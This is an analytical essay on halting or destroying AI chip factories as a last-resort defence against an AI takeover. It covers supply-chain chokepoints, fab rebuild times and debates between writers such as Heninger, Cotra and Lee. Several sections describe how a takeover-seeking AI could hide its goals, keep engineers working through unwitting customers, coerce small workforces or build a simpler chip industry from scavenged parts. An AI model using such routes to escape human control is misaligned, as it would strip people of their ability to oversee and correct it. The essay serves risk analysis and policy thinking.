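# Shutting down or destroying chip factories as a last resort against an AI takeover

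## What it would mean to cut off the supply of AI chips

Companies train and run AI models on specialized processors called AI chips, and a handful of factories make nearly all of them. If people suspected that an AI system was taking control, they could try to stop the production or delivery of these chips by ordering the factories to halt, disabling their machines or, as a last resort, destroying the factories. A supply halt is any deliberate stop of this kind, reversible or not, and the term covers spare parts as well as new chips.

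The option matters most when officials have strong evidence, but not proof, that an AI system is escaping human control. They fear a takeover, in which one or more AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against people's will. With proof, they might accept almost any harm to prevent that, but on a weak suspicion they would accept very little. When the evidence is strong but inconclusive, they have to ask how fast a halt would weaken the AI, how much it would harm everyone else, and whether they could undo it if the alarm turned out to be false.

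The idea of slowing computing through its chip factories predates the current AI boom. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay mainly about computer emulations of human brains, Gwern compared the chip industry to a bow tie, with a few factories at the knot and the many uses for their chips spreading out from it. At the time, fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing. Gwern expected the industry to stay concentrated because factories kept getting more expensive and had to make enormous numbers of chips to recover their cost. Manufacturing of AI chips has since become even more concentrated, with a single company making almost all of them.

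### From design to data centre

An AI chip begins as a design. The main designers are Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD in the United States and Huawei in China, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends. Nvidia's chips supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025.

Most of these companies do not make their own chips. They send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints them onto silicon wafers in its chip factories, or fabs. TSMC makes nearly all of the world's AI chips, and most of its fabs are in Taiwan. New construction will not change that soon. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reported that nearly 20 chipmaking and packaging plants were in development, 13 of them in Taiwan. TSMC's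 German plant and its first Japanese plant are for older types of chip, used in cars, industry and image sensors. Samsung and Intel compete with TSMC, and Elon Musk aims to reach volume production at his planned Terafab in the second half of 2028, though he concedes that the schedule is very uncertain.

The fabs depend in turn on EUV lithography, which prints chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines. Each costs about $200 million, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026), and ships in 40 freight containers. The optics come from the German firm Zeiss, which worked with ASML on mirrors with more than 100 precisely engineered layers.

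The most expensive part of a finished AI chip is its high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory that sits beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it and ship it to TSMC, whose packaging plants join memory and processor into one unit. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in April that CoWoS is still the company's main method for large AI packages (TSMC, 2026). Contract manufacturers such as Taiwan's Foxconn and Quanta then build the packaged chips into servers. At the data centre, the owner adds networking, storage, cooling and power, which Epoch AI leaves out of its estimates of what a chip costs to produce.

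Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself.

China also has its own supply chain. After American export controls restricted its access to TSMC, Huawei turned to other manufacturers for its Ascend chips, which made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, still has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. A halt that covered only TSMC and its suppliers would therefore cut the world's supply of AI chips to a small fraction of its current level, and most of the remaining supply would be Chinese.

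The effect of a halt also depends on where in the supply chain it happens. If ASML stopped shipping, existing fabs would keep working with the machines they have, and output would suffer only as expansion plans failed and spare parts ran short. A halt at TSMC or the memory makers would affect data centres sooner, but not immediately, because the plants are full of unfinished chips. TSMC reported 87 days of inventory in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), but that figure covers all its products, so it is only a rough guide to AI chips. To keep new chips out of data centres from the first day, governments would have to stop deliveries as well as production.

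### Three grades of action

"Shutting down the fabs" can mean very different things, and the important difference is how long the chip supply would stay cut off after people decided to restore it.

The mildest version is an order to stop work or stop shipping, which leaves equipment and staff in place. Fabs run around the clock, and even after a halt like this, restarting them would take time. When the Texas power grid failed in February 2021, chip plants belonging to Samsung, NXP and Infineon closed for several weeks. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief from a Georgetown University research centre, reports that the closure cost Samsung alone over $270 million. A planned stop would presumably go better than a blackout, but a fair guess is that restarting would still take weeks, provided the halt is short enough that engineers and suppliers have not gone elsewhere.

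Disabling machines goes further. The building and staff remain, but critical machines will not run until specialists have repaired them, which takes months. (ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable some machines remotely.) How many months would depend heavily on the toolmakers. ASML takes 22 weeks to build and test one EUV machine and wants to cut that to 15 or 16, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. A repair should be quicker. If repair proved impossible, the fab would need a new machine, which takes more than a year to arrive after it is ordered, according to Jacob (2026), *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years*. A halt intended to last months could therefore last much longer, especially if ASML were unwilling to help.

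Destroying fabs or their machinery would take years to undo, and nobody could cancel it the way a government can easily lift an order to stop work. Being able to lift an order is useful after a false alarm, but dangerous if an AI system has gained influence over the people who give the orders. Destruction removes that danger, but a mistake would also last for years, and a mistake is possible when the evidence is strong but uncertain.

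### How long a lost fab takes to replace

Published figures for how long it takes to build a fab range from under two years to seven, mostly because they cover different stages of the work. VerWey averaged the time from the start of construction to first production for 635 new fabs from 1990 to 2020. That leaves out permits, and many of those fabs were far simpler than today's. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, which has worked on close to 300 fabs, also counts design and permits in his figure for the United States, reported by Semiconductor Digest. TSMC's Wei adds the ramp, the period in which a new fab builds up to full output.

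| Source | What the figure covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| VerWey | Start of construction to first production, world average, 1990–2020 | 682 days |
| VerWey | The same, Taiwan, 2010–2020 | 642 days |
| VerWey | The same, United States, 2010–2020 | 918 days |
| Semiconductor Digest | Building one very large fab in Taiwan | about 20 months |
| Semiconductor Digest | Permits and design to first wafers, United States | 38 months |
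| TSMC | Building a new fab | 2–3 years |
| TSMC | Ramp after building | a further 1–2 years |
| TSMC | A new manufacturing process: development, building and ramp | 5–7 years |

The most useful estimate of the time needed to replace a lost fab is three to five years, the sum of Wei's estimates for construction and ramp-up. The development work that extends the total to seven years would not have to be repeated, because the manufacturing process already exists. Ramp-up should be included because a fab that has just opened makes few chips. At TSMC's second Arizona fab, for example, construction was complete by April 2026, and volume production will follow more than a year later.

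One current project looks faster, at less than two years from announcement to production. Liu reported in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that TSMC decided in October 2026 to build another fab in the Taiwanese city of Tainan and start production in the first half of 2028. But TSMC already has a cluster of fabs there, and groundwork may have begun before the announcement.

Machines account for most of the cost of rebuilding a fab and probably for much of the delay. A leading fab costs over $20 billion, of which the building accounts for only $4–6 billion, and it can hold 2,000 process tools. EUV machines would be especially hard to replace in large numbers. ASML shipped 48 of them in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. It has planned for a capacity of 110 a year by 2028 and still expects to fall short of demand. If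 fabs lost 100 EUV machines, replacing them would take ASML's entire output for about two years at the 2025 rate, or about eleven months at the 2028 rate.

All of these estimates assume the rest of the industry is working normally. Blaschitz attributes Taiwan's speed to experience, saying that construction drawings there omit half the detail a Western contractor would expect because the builders do the work every day. Running a fab also takes know-how that staff have but nobody has written down. If a halt hit many fabs at once, or scattered the people who build and run them, three to five years would be too optimistic. A government that waived permits and gave one site priority for every machine might be faster, at least for a single fab.

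### New chips and chips already running

A supply halt stops new AI chips but leaves the installed stock running. The installed stock is all the AI chips that have already been delivered and still work. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025.

A halt in production would stop the stock of AI chips from growing, but it would not take away the chips already installed. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the computing power of the installed stock will eventually grow at roughly the same rate. A year after a halt, the AI would then have at most about 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had (1 ÷ 2.5). It would still have as much as on the day of the halt, minus whatever had broken down.

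*How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an estimate that larger numbers of chips account for 40% of the growth in the computing power used for AI training runs, and better chips for about 27%. The remaining third comes from longer training runs, which a halt in chip production would not prevent. A halt would hinder an AI system from the first months if the system still needed far more computing power before it could act without people. A system that could already carry out its plans on the installed chips would lose computing power only as they wore out. The outcome would then depend on how long the chips lasted and who or what could make replacements.

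Most of the steps in the supply chain that would have to be stopped take place in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, while most of the AI chips already in use are in the United States. The governments best placed to stop production are therefore mostly not the ones best placed to turn off existing computers.

People who have thought about AI takeover draw four conclusions about cutting off the supply of chips. Some think the need for new chips would give people real leverage until late in a takeover, because hardware wears out and for now only human industry can replace it. Others expect this leverage to fail. They argue that an AI capable of a takeover would wait until it could do without human chipmakers, or would find ways to keep them working. A more radical group wants governments to close down AI chip production before any crisis, while there is still time to do it by agreement.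 A fourth group thinks anyone who fears a takeover should target the computers that are already running instead of the chip factories.

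## The case that AI's need for new chips leaves people a late option

An AI system that escaped human control could copy its software from one computer to another, but it could not copy the computers. Some people think this would leave humanity a way to weaken it even after losing control of the software. In its strongest form the argument has four steps:

1. AI runs on chips, and the chips wear out, along with the power and cooling equipment around them.
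2. Replacements come from a supply chain that cannot work without people.
3. An AI could not quickly build a supply chain of its own, because chipmaking takes enormous factories and know-how that engineers have never written down.
4. People could therefore withhold replacements from an AI that already controlled the data centres, and it would weaken as its hardware failed.

An AI that wants new chips needs every stage of the supply chain to work, from mining to packaging, so people could cut off its supply by halting just one stage that has no substitute. They would not have to understand the AI, find all its copies or outwit it on a computer network, where it might be far more capable than they are.

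Each of the best-known arguments for this view supports only some of its steps, and the people who made them were not proposing to halt the chip supply in response to a takeover.

### An AI that killed its suppliers

Jeffrey Heninger described AI's dependence on people in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, an essay that the research group AI Impacts published in May 2023. (TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did.) He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who had written that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. Heninger replied that both sides could lose such a conflict, because the dead would include everyone who kept the AI running.

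His list of dependencies starts with electricity. Data centres draw power from a grid, people run the power plants, and many parts of the system can break and need replacing. He estimates that GPUs, the kind of AI chip that Nvidia sells, last about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each step has only a few key companies, in different parts of the world, and their engineers learn much of what they know through apprenticeship and experience. Other organizations have found this knowledge hard to copy.

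These dependencies would fail at very different speeds. Without staff, the grid would probably go down long before the chips wore out, so an AI that killed everyone might lose power quite soon. A supply halt is much milder, because it would withhold only chips and their spare parts, leaving the power plants running and the repair crews at work. Heninger's essay is therefore strong evidence that today's AI cannot do without people, but much weaker evidence that an AI would be in trouble after a year or two without new chips.

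Other writers accept the point about extinction. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, argues in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) that AI systems would have to be able to maintain and expand their own hardware before they killed the last human, or they would cause their own collapse too. According to The Sociable, the think tank RAND also lists survival without human maintainers among the things an AI would need to wipe out humanity.

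Heninger considers the objection that an AI might work out how to make chips and run a power grid without people. He replies that it could not be sure of succeeding until it had tried. Better robots would help but would not guarantee success, since most people have good hands and still find new manual skills hard to learn. If the AI practised first, people would have a good chance of noticing. Heninger thinks an AI would be much easier to catch making semiconductors than lying about its goals.

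That last reply assumes that people would find an AI-run chip factory alarming, but they may not, because automating a fab is also good business. Cotra expects AI companies, fabs and toolmakers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it. An AI could then get all the practice it needed in the open, on its owners' orders, and people would see this as rising productivity rather than as the warning Heninger expects.

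He also considers an AI that persuades or enslaves the people with the right skills. He answers that it would need the cooperation of everyone who mattered, and that they are spread across many countries, which makes them harder to win over than a small, hand-picked group. This is a good reply if the AI has to convert people to its cause. But chip engineers already make chips for AI companies, and an AI that secretly acted through an ordinary customer would only need them to keep doing their jobs.

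The argument also assumes that the AI has long-term goals, because otherwise it might not care whether it survived. Heninger accepts this, and adds that an AI without such goals would have less reason to seize power. He still allows that an AI might destroy both people and itself, as some human murderers do, in which case its need for new chips would not deter it.

One reader complained in the comments that Heninger had never tried to think like an AI that wanted to solve these problems, and so had missed obvious partial solutions and overstated the problems. That criticism is fair, but it weakens the modest version of his claim less. In its newsletter, AI Impacts (2023) summarized Heninger as arguing that AI systems are *currently* too reliant on human-supported infrastructure to cause extinction easily without putting themselves at risk. A partial solution might keep some computers running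 for longer, but an AI that killed everyone would be risking its survival on that solution.

### Why chipmaking stays in a few places

Heninger observes that each step of chip production has only a few suppliers. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern gives reasons beyond the rising price of fabs to expect this to last. One is that wages are a small part of a fab's costs, less than 10% in the newer American fabs of the early 2000s, so a newcomer gains little by hiring cheaper workers.

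The gap widens with experience, because the more a factory makes, the cheaper or better its products tend to become. Gwern cites research that found this pattern in about 60 areas of technology. In one of his examples, engineers in Princeton built an early computer from mass-market vacuum tubes in the 1940s. They learned that expensive tubes advertised for their long life were often less reliable than mass-produced ones.

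The number of companies that can make the most advanced chips has fallen as costs have risen. Twenty manufacturers could produce the 130-nanometre generation, but only five could produce the 22- and 20-nanometre generations about a decade later. The number is now close to one for AI chips.

Gwern's cost figures are old, and fab costs have risen more slowly than some people expected. A fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010. Gwern quotes the investor Steve Jurvetson, who wrote in 2004 that the price, then about $3 billion, was doubling every three years. At that rate a fab would now cost nearly $500 billion. A more recent blog post, *The Silicon Leash*, puts the cost at $20–40 billion, and other sources say over $20 billion. That is four to eight times the 2010 price, before adjusting for inflation. The same post gives $180–380 million for an EUV machine, whereas lithography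 machines cost about $40 million in 2009. Gwern thought a leading fab might pass $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s. Fabs still cost far less than that, but the cost has risen enough to keep almost everyone out of the industry.

He anticipates the objection that pressure on big fabs would drive the industry towards many small ones, but he thinks the economies of scale are too large for this to happen easily. If it did, chips would become more expensive and progress would slow, which is what a regulator trying to delay computing would want.

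But Gwern was thinking about companies, and a company that spends ten times the market price to make its chips goes bankrupt. An AI fighting for survival might accept almost any cost. Economies of scale make small-scale chipmaking ruinously inefficient, but not necessarily impossible. Physical limits matter more, because the AI would still need EUV machines to make leading chips, and no amount of money will produce one quickly if ASML refuses to sell.

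*The Silicon Leash* adds that a fab depends on the economy around it. Its chemical suppliers also sell to makers of cars, sensors and medical devices, and might shut down a product line if those customers disappeared. Qualifying a new supplier of chemicals pure enough for chipmaking takes two to three years. If an AI seized the fabs but let the rest of the economy collapse, the fabs could therefore stop working. Even if it cared only about chips, the AI would have to keep a large part of human industry running and pay for it.

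Gwern doubts that anyone could build a competitive fab in secret, because a fab is large, needs special construction and uses a lot of power and water. So if people stopped the known fabs as a late option, they could probably tell whether someone was building a replacement.

Gwern thinks states could slow the industry but small groups could not. A small group might set production back in one region, but companies would rebuild elsewhere and expand their other fabs, so the delay would last years at most. He also thinks such groups have poor judgement, because when many people decide separately whether a danger justifies drastic action, the first to act will usually be those who overestimate the danger most. Governments have working ways of reaching decisions, can use subsidies, regulations and penalties, and can put pressure on other countries.

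Gwern's historical examples are Ming China, which ended its great sea voyages, and Tokugawa Japan, which suppressed firearms. In both cases a single government was restricting activity in its own territory. Halting AI chip production would require several governments to act during an emergency. Gwern also wrote when every existing fab of interest seemed to be in a country allied with the United States. Huawei's supply chain in China makes that assumption out of date.

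Hard drives provide the clearest evidence that concentrated industries recover slowly. In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit an area with about a quarter of the world's hard-drive manufacturing capacity. One flooded plant restarted in December, but prices stayed high. Backblaze, which buys drives in bulk to store customers' data, did not see its earlier low price again until September 2013. After the factories reopened, Gwern saw no sign of prices catching up with their old downward trend. He predicted later prices assuming they would not catch up, and even those predictions proved too optimistic.

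Even so, anyone willing to pay could still buy a hard drive. When only part of an industry stops, the remaining output goes to whoever offers the most, and an AI with money might well outbid everyone else. To deprive it of chips, people would have to stop nearly all production or control who received the chips still being made.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

An AI could also take over the existing fabs and try to run them without their staff. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee asks what would happen if everyone who worked in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan have tacit knowledge that textbooks leave out, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a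 particular fault.

Lee's thought experiment fits a supply halt even better than it fits extinction. If engineers everywhere refused to work, an AI in control of their fabs would, like Lee's survivors, have all the equipment but no experience. It might learn faster than the survivors, but the fabs' routines would already be broken and it would have nobody to ask.

Lee's estimate of decades is a guess, which he calls only quite possible. The closest evidence is the gap between TSMC and Samsung, which buy the same machines from ASML. *The Silicon Leash* reports that in 2025 more than 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometre chips came out working, compared with about 50% of Samsung's. Samsung has been trying to catch up since 2018 or 2019, with a comparable research budget. The post also says that TSMC trained American engineers in Taiwan for 12 to 18 months before they worked at its Arizona fab.

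If these figures are roughly right, they show that know-how is slow to copy even when skilled people try hard, and that a chipmaker can get by without the best of it. A fab that throws away half its chips loses a lot of money, but it still delivers the other half. An AI might accept Samsung's results, or much worse ones. But Samsung has thousands of experienced engineers and Lee's survivors would be starting from nothing, so the comparison is weak evidence of how an AI would do without any help.

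Cotra replies to Lee that companies may train AI systems on this kind of knowledge, because automating a Taiwanese technician's work would be profitable. Cotra adds that AI systems may become so good at learning in general that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Both possibilities depend on progress that has not happened yet, and forecasts of when AI could do without human workers differ by decades.

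*The Silicon Leash* argues that an AI that took control by force would lose chipmaking know-how entirely, because nobody can extract it from people who will not cooperate. That may be true of force, but TSMC gets this know-how from its engineers every day by paying them. An AI could do the same if the engineers did not know they were working for it or did not mind.

### Deterrence and a usable lever

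All this supports the conclusion that AI systems today need people, that the chip industry would be very hard to rebuild without them, and that an AI that planned ahead would therefore have good reason to keep its suppliers alive and working. It does not show that those people could use the AI's dependence to defeat it.

Cotra thinks an AI would have to become self-sufficient before it could safely kill everyone, but that it could plausibly take over the world and stay firmly in control while people still did key physical jobs for it. Similarly, a dictator who depends on farmers for food has a reason not to kill them, but that dependence does not by itself give them a way to remove him.

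Deterrence works without anyone acting, because the AI only has to recognize that it would be worse off without its suppliers. But to use that dependence against the AI, people would have to withhold supplies deliberately while it tried to stop them.

People would first have to know that a takeover was happening, and the AI could make this difficult. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI weaker than humanity would have reason to hide its goals. Even if it still needed human labour, it could build up power by influencing leaders and public opinion or by paying people and companies to work for it. Engineers who saw only normal orders from a normal customer would have no reason to stop work.

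The people an AI needs would also have to be free to refuse. How easily an AI could prevent that depends on how many of them there are. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems, too many for an AI to easily threaten or recruit. She worries more about a time when the number has fallen to thousands or hundreds, because a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might then be enough. Lee thinks a society run by AI, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, could become possible a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people would not accept it. He also doubts that a few thousand workers would be enough, because someone has to be present at every mine and telephone pole where a machine cannot finish the job.

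A large workforce is harder to coerce but also harder to organize into a strike. The late option doesn't need a mass strike because chip production is concentrated, as Gwern describes. If TSMC stopped, it would make little difference that millions of miners and electricians were still working. But the same concentration means that an AI trying to prevent a halt would have only a few companies and governments to influence. People would have the advantage only if they still controlled an essential stage of production when they realized what was happening.

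Finally, a halt in chip production would have to weaken the AI enough, and soon enough, to justify the harm to people, who also depend on AI and its hardware. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organization can keep the legal authority and physical access to switch off an AI system and still find it very hard to do, because it has no other way to run its finances, deliveries or medical services. Backup systems, staff who still know how to do the work and rehearsed procedures for switching over would reduce the harm. Without them, people might give in before the AI did. If GPUs last anything like the five to seven years that Heninger suggests, people could have to hold out for a long time.

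The threat of a halt might be useful even if nobody carried it out. *The Silicon Leash* argues that neither people nor a very advanced AI could safely turn on the other, and favours a deal between them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also allows that such a deal might benefit both sides, but expects a self-preserving AI to keep it only until it could take over. Meanwhile, the threat would give the AI a strong reason to automate chipmaking or gain influence over the fabs. People would therefore have more bargaining power early on, while an AI still needed tens of millions of them, than in the late emergency for which proponents would reserve a halt.

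## The case that the option would fail in a real takeover

An AI that needed new chips might get around a supply halt in several ways. It could take control while people still ran the fabs, expecting to secure its own supply before its existing chips wore out. It could build a much simpler chip industry than today's. Or it could get people to keep making chips for it. Human cooperation is the most serious problem today because it requires no new technology. The other two routes will matter more as robots improve.

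### Acting before it has its own fabs

A cautious AI could take over before it was able to replace its human suppliers, contrary to what Heninger's argument implies. It would only need to be confident of having working fabs before too many of its chips failed, which could be years after the takeover. It could put off replacing other supplies as well. If homes and factories stopped using electricity, the fuel at power plants would last the data centres much longer.

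Waiting would also be dangerous for the AI. People might discover it and shut it down, or another developer might build a rival AI with different goals. An AI that expected either might act early and accept a fair chance of running out of chips later. This makes its dependence on people a weaker deterrent.

How much this objection matters depends on the state of the fabs. If people had only ordered them to stop, an AI that had taken control could cancel the order and restart them. If people had destroyed them, the AI would have to rebuild, which takes three to five years even when the rest of the industry is healthy. Heninger thinks GPUs last about five to seven years, so the AI would have little time to spare before its existing chips wore out. Destroying the fabs therefore answers the objection better than ordering them to stop, but it would also do more damage if the alarm were false.

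People who think a halt would work can reply that the AI's confidence might be misplaced. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers AI that can do all of the industry's engineering and planning. Such AI, it concedes, might speed up fab engineering 100 to 1,000 times and quickly train more repair technicians. Without humanoid robots, though, the AI would still have to wait for ASML's lithography machines. That wait limits how fast an AI could build new fabs much more than how fast it could restart old ones.

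Human newcomers also find chipmaking hard, even with plenty of money and no need to hide. Elon Musk's companies already build electric cars and reusable rockets, but Sherwood News' *Musk's Terafab might be his most technically difficult challenge yet* suggests that making chips could be harder than either. An AI might be a far better engineer than anyone at Terafab, but it would be planning a project that no AI had ever completed, and a mistake could be fatal.

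A delay would also give people time to find the AI or take back the data centres. An AI that still had to learn chipmaking, build robots and test them would spend months or years doing visible physical work. The delay would help only if enough people were alive and free to act. If the AI already controlled the police and armed forces, a few extra years might make no difference.

### A much simpler chip industry

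The human chip industry may be a poor guide to what an AI would need, since an AI might accept very high costs for a process it could build and run by itself. Two people argued about this in the comments under Steven Byrnes's essay *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), which describes how a small project using very little computing power might suddenly produce an AI far more capable than people.

The sceptic in the exchange claimed that an AI's robots and chips depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months if civilization collapsed. The other commenter asked what exactly would break if everyone died and left one AI as capable as a brilliant scientist, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and GPUs reportedly last for decades if kept cool and clean. The robots could repair each other and collect more chips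 and panels, first from nearby houses and then from data centres. That would give the AI the long time it would need to build a chip industry.

The sceptic replied that power grids would fail within days, but the AI in the story had a solar panel so that it would not need a grid. Once this was clear, the sceptic conceded that such an AI could rebuild the supply chain, though slowly and with difficulty. The claim about weeks or months is therefore reasonable for an AI that relies on the grid and large data centres, but the sceptic did not defend it for one that can run on scavenged parts.

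The commenter who defended rebuilding thought a minimal chip industry could be far simpler than today's. The main example was electron-beam lithography, which draws a chip's pattern directly with a beam of electrons. It can draw finer details than EUV light, and the commenter said the machines are vastly easier to build. They are also very slow, so production would require millions of them. People would never pay for the square kilometres of warehouses needed to hold them, but an AI with no alternative might.

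A rough calculation supports the part about speed. The time needed to draw one layer of a chip's pattern is

time = (charge needed per unit of area × area drawn) ÷ beam current.

A standard wafer is 30 centimetres across and covers about 700 square centimetres. Suppose an electron beam has to draw on half of that area, the coating needs 30 microcoulombs of charge per square centimetre, and the beam carries 100 nanoamperes. These round numbers are illustrative, and fairly generous for very fine patterns. One layer on one wafer would then take about 29 hours. An EUV machine handles very roughly 200 wafers an hour, so it would take nearly 6,000 single-beam machines to match one EUV machine, and nearly 600,000 to match 100. With a less sensitive coating, which needs more charge, or a weaker beam, the number could reach the millions.

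An AI replacing only broken chips would need far fewer machines than that. It could also use machines with many beams, which are faster but much harder to build, so the idea would lose some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

Lithography is also only one part of conventional chipmaking, which the technology site Live in the Future describes as hundreds of steps in sequence. Electron beams would remove the need for masks, the patterned plates that fabs shine light through or reflect it from. Each layer of a chip has its own mask, which costs $100,000 to $500,000 and takes weeks to make. A start-up called Fab2 hopes to build a new kind of fab around this advantage. But an AI would still need pure silicon, chemicals and machines for etching, along with memory and packaging. It could simplify these steps too, perhaps by making older and less efficient chips, but nobody has shown how small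 a complete chip industry could be.

The argument also depends on how much computing power the AI needs. If one chip can run an AI as capable as a brilliant scientist, a few thousand scavenged chips would make a formidable workforce. If the AI needs a large data centre with fast connections between its chips, scattered GPUs from people's homes are of little use. For this reason, the sceptic thought that today's hardware outside AI companies could not support a very powerful AI. The reply was that future AI will probably need much less hardware, and that running an AI takes less hardware than training one.

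The most important difference in a supply halt is that people would still be alive, so they could notice a huge new factory and try to stop it. But the AI might also still have a working power grid and human workers, which would make the factory far easier to build. An AI could therefore plausibly get around a halt in the long run by building a simpler chip industry, but this would probably be too slow to help an AI that was short of chips from the start.

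### When AI could do without people

All this would matter much less if AI soon became self-sufficient, able to maintain and expand its hardware without people. In January 2026, Cotra thought this might happen within five years and was more likely than not to happen within ten. In the later debate, Lee put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

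Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra notes that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and she thinks poor software is the main reason they aren't very useful. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful quite suddenly. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also a serious problem. Human hands have many touch sensors and can move very precisely, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days.

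Lee's pessimism comes partly from reporting on simpler machines. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small robots were delivering lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He also points to Waymo. Its self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly a decade ago, but the last 1% took much longer than people expected.

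Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. Cotra asks whether a clear trend of production doubling every year would justify a faster forecast. If production started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled annually, the total built would reach about 10 million in ten years and pass 100 million in the fourteenth year. Cotra thinks millions of robots might be enough to sustain a reasonably large AI population, so this growth would be roughly fast enough for her forecast if the early robots lasted. It would be too slow if the AIs needed as many robots as Lee thinks.

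Cotra's forecast does not depend entirely on humanoid robots. She suggests that very capable AI might invent something closer to biology, such as tiny machines that build copies of themselves from common materials. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way eventually, but thinks it might take decades.

Cotra's answer to Lee about tacit knowledge depends partly on companies choosing to automate chipmaking. She expects them to, because AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can supply. Lee doubts that automation would increase a fab's output much. He expects machines already do most of the routine work, leaving people to deal with unusual faults, and that work is the hardest to automate.

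AI could also be capable of self-sufficiency without having achieved it. Cotra gives the example of people continuing to build and repair power plants themselves even after AI could do the work with robots. If everyone then died, the AI might struggle to build enough robots to keep the grid running. In principle, people could keep their leverage by reserving some essential jobs for themselves, but Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

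Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, later split automation into three stages. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce anything at all without people, even if output collapses. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output. The post forecasts that AI research will reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year, and that the resulting AI would then learn to run mines, fabs and power plants.

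These stages suggest that a supply halt would lose its force gradually. An AI industry that had only just reached adequacy could survive without people, but losing them would still be catastrophic for it. But officials might not know which stage they were in. According to the post, nobody would bother to hand research over to AI when it could barely do the job, so the first threshold could pass unnoticed. Cotra expects similar uncertainty about self-sufficiency, during a period when robots do most of the work and nobody knows whether the remaining people are still essential. A government could halt supply by sending engineers home during that period and discover too late that the AI no longer needed them.

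### Robots in chip factories

Chipmakers are already trying to automate much of the work that fabs still need people for. On 1 September 2026, Samsung set up a permanent team to develop and deploy fab robots, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*. The team will probably start with equipment maintenance, which Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, describes as still heavily dependent on engineers.

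Samsung is starting with basic preparation, such as planning the robots' routes and deciding where to keep parts. Maintenance procedures differ from machine to machine, so engineers have to standardize them before robots can take over. Dextro, a robot launched in 2024 by the chipmaking equipment company Lam Research, already does some of this work by installing, securing and cleaning parts that wear out. An industry source told Korea JoongAng Daily that fabs should be easier to automate than most workplaces because the routes and equipment are fixed. That supports Cotra's view for fabs, but it is much weaker evidence about mines or telephone poles.

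Other jobs are simpler. According to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*, even modern fabs use people to unpack products and move materials between floors. In older fabs, workers still push wafers around on carts. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are discussing common charging equipment that different companies' robots can share. They presumably expect to use a lot of robots, since they would hardly need shared chargers for a few experimental machines.

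Samsung wants to turn its factories into AI-driven plants by 2030, but its public claims go further than its evidence. 아시아경제's *삼성, 휴머노이드 투입한 '자율형 팹' 선언…"로봇이 장비 점검"* (2026) describes a video Samsung showed in March 2026, in which a mobile robot brings parts to a faulty machine and a humanoid inspects it. A Samsung executive said that this approach would cut the time needed to restore production to about a third. Exame's *Não é só o smartphone* (2026) points out that reports of the plan omit how long the robots take to do each job and how often people have to step in. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell how close Samsung's fabs are to running without staff.

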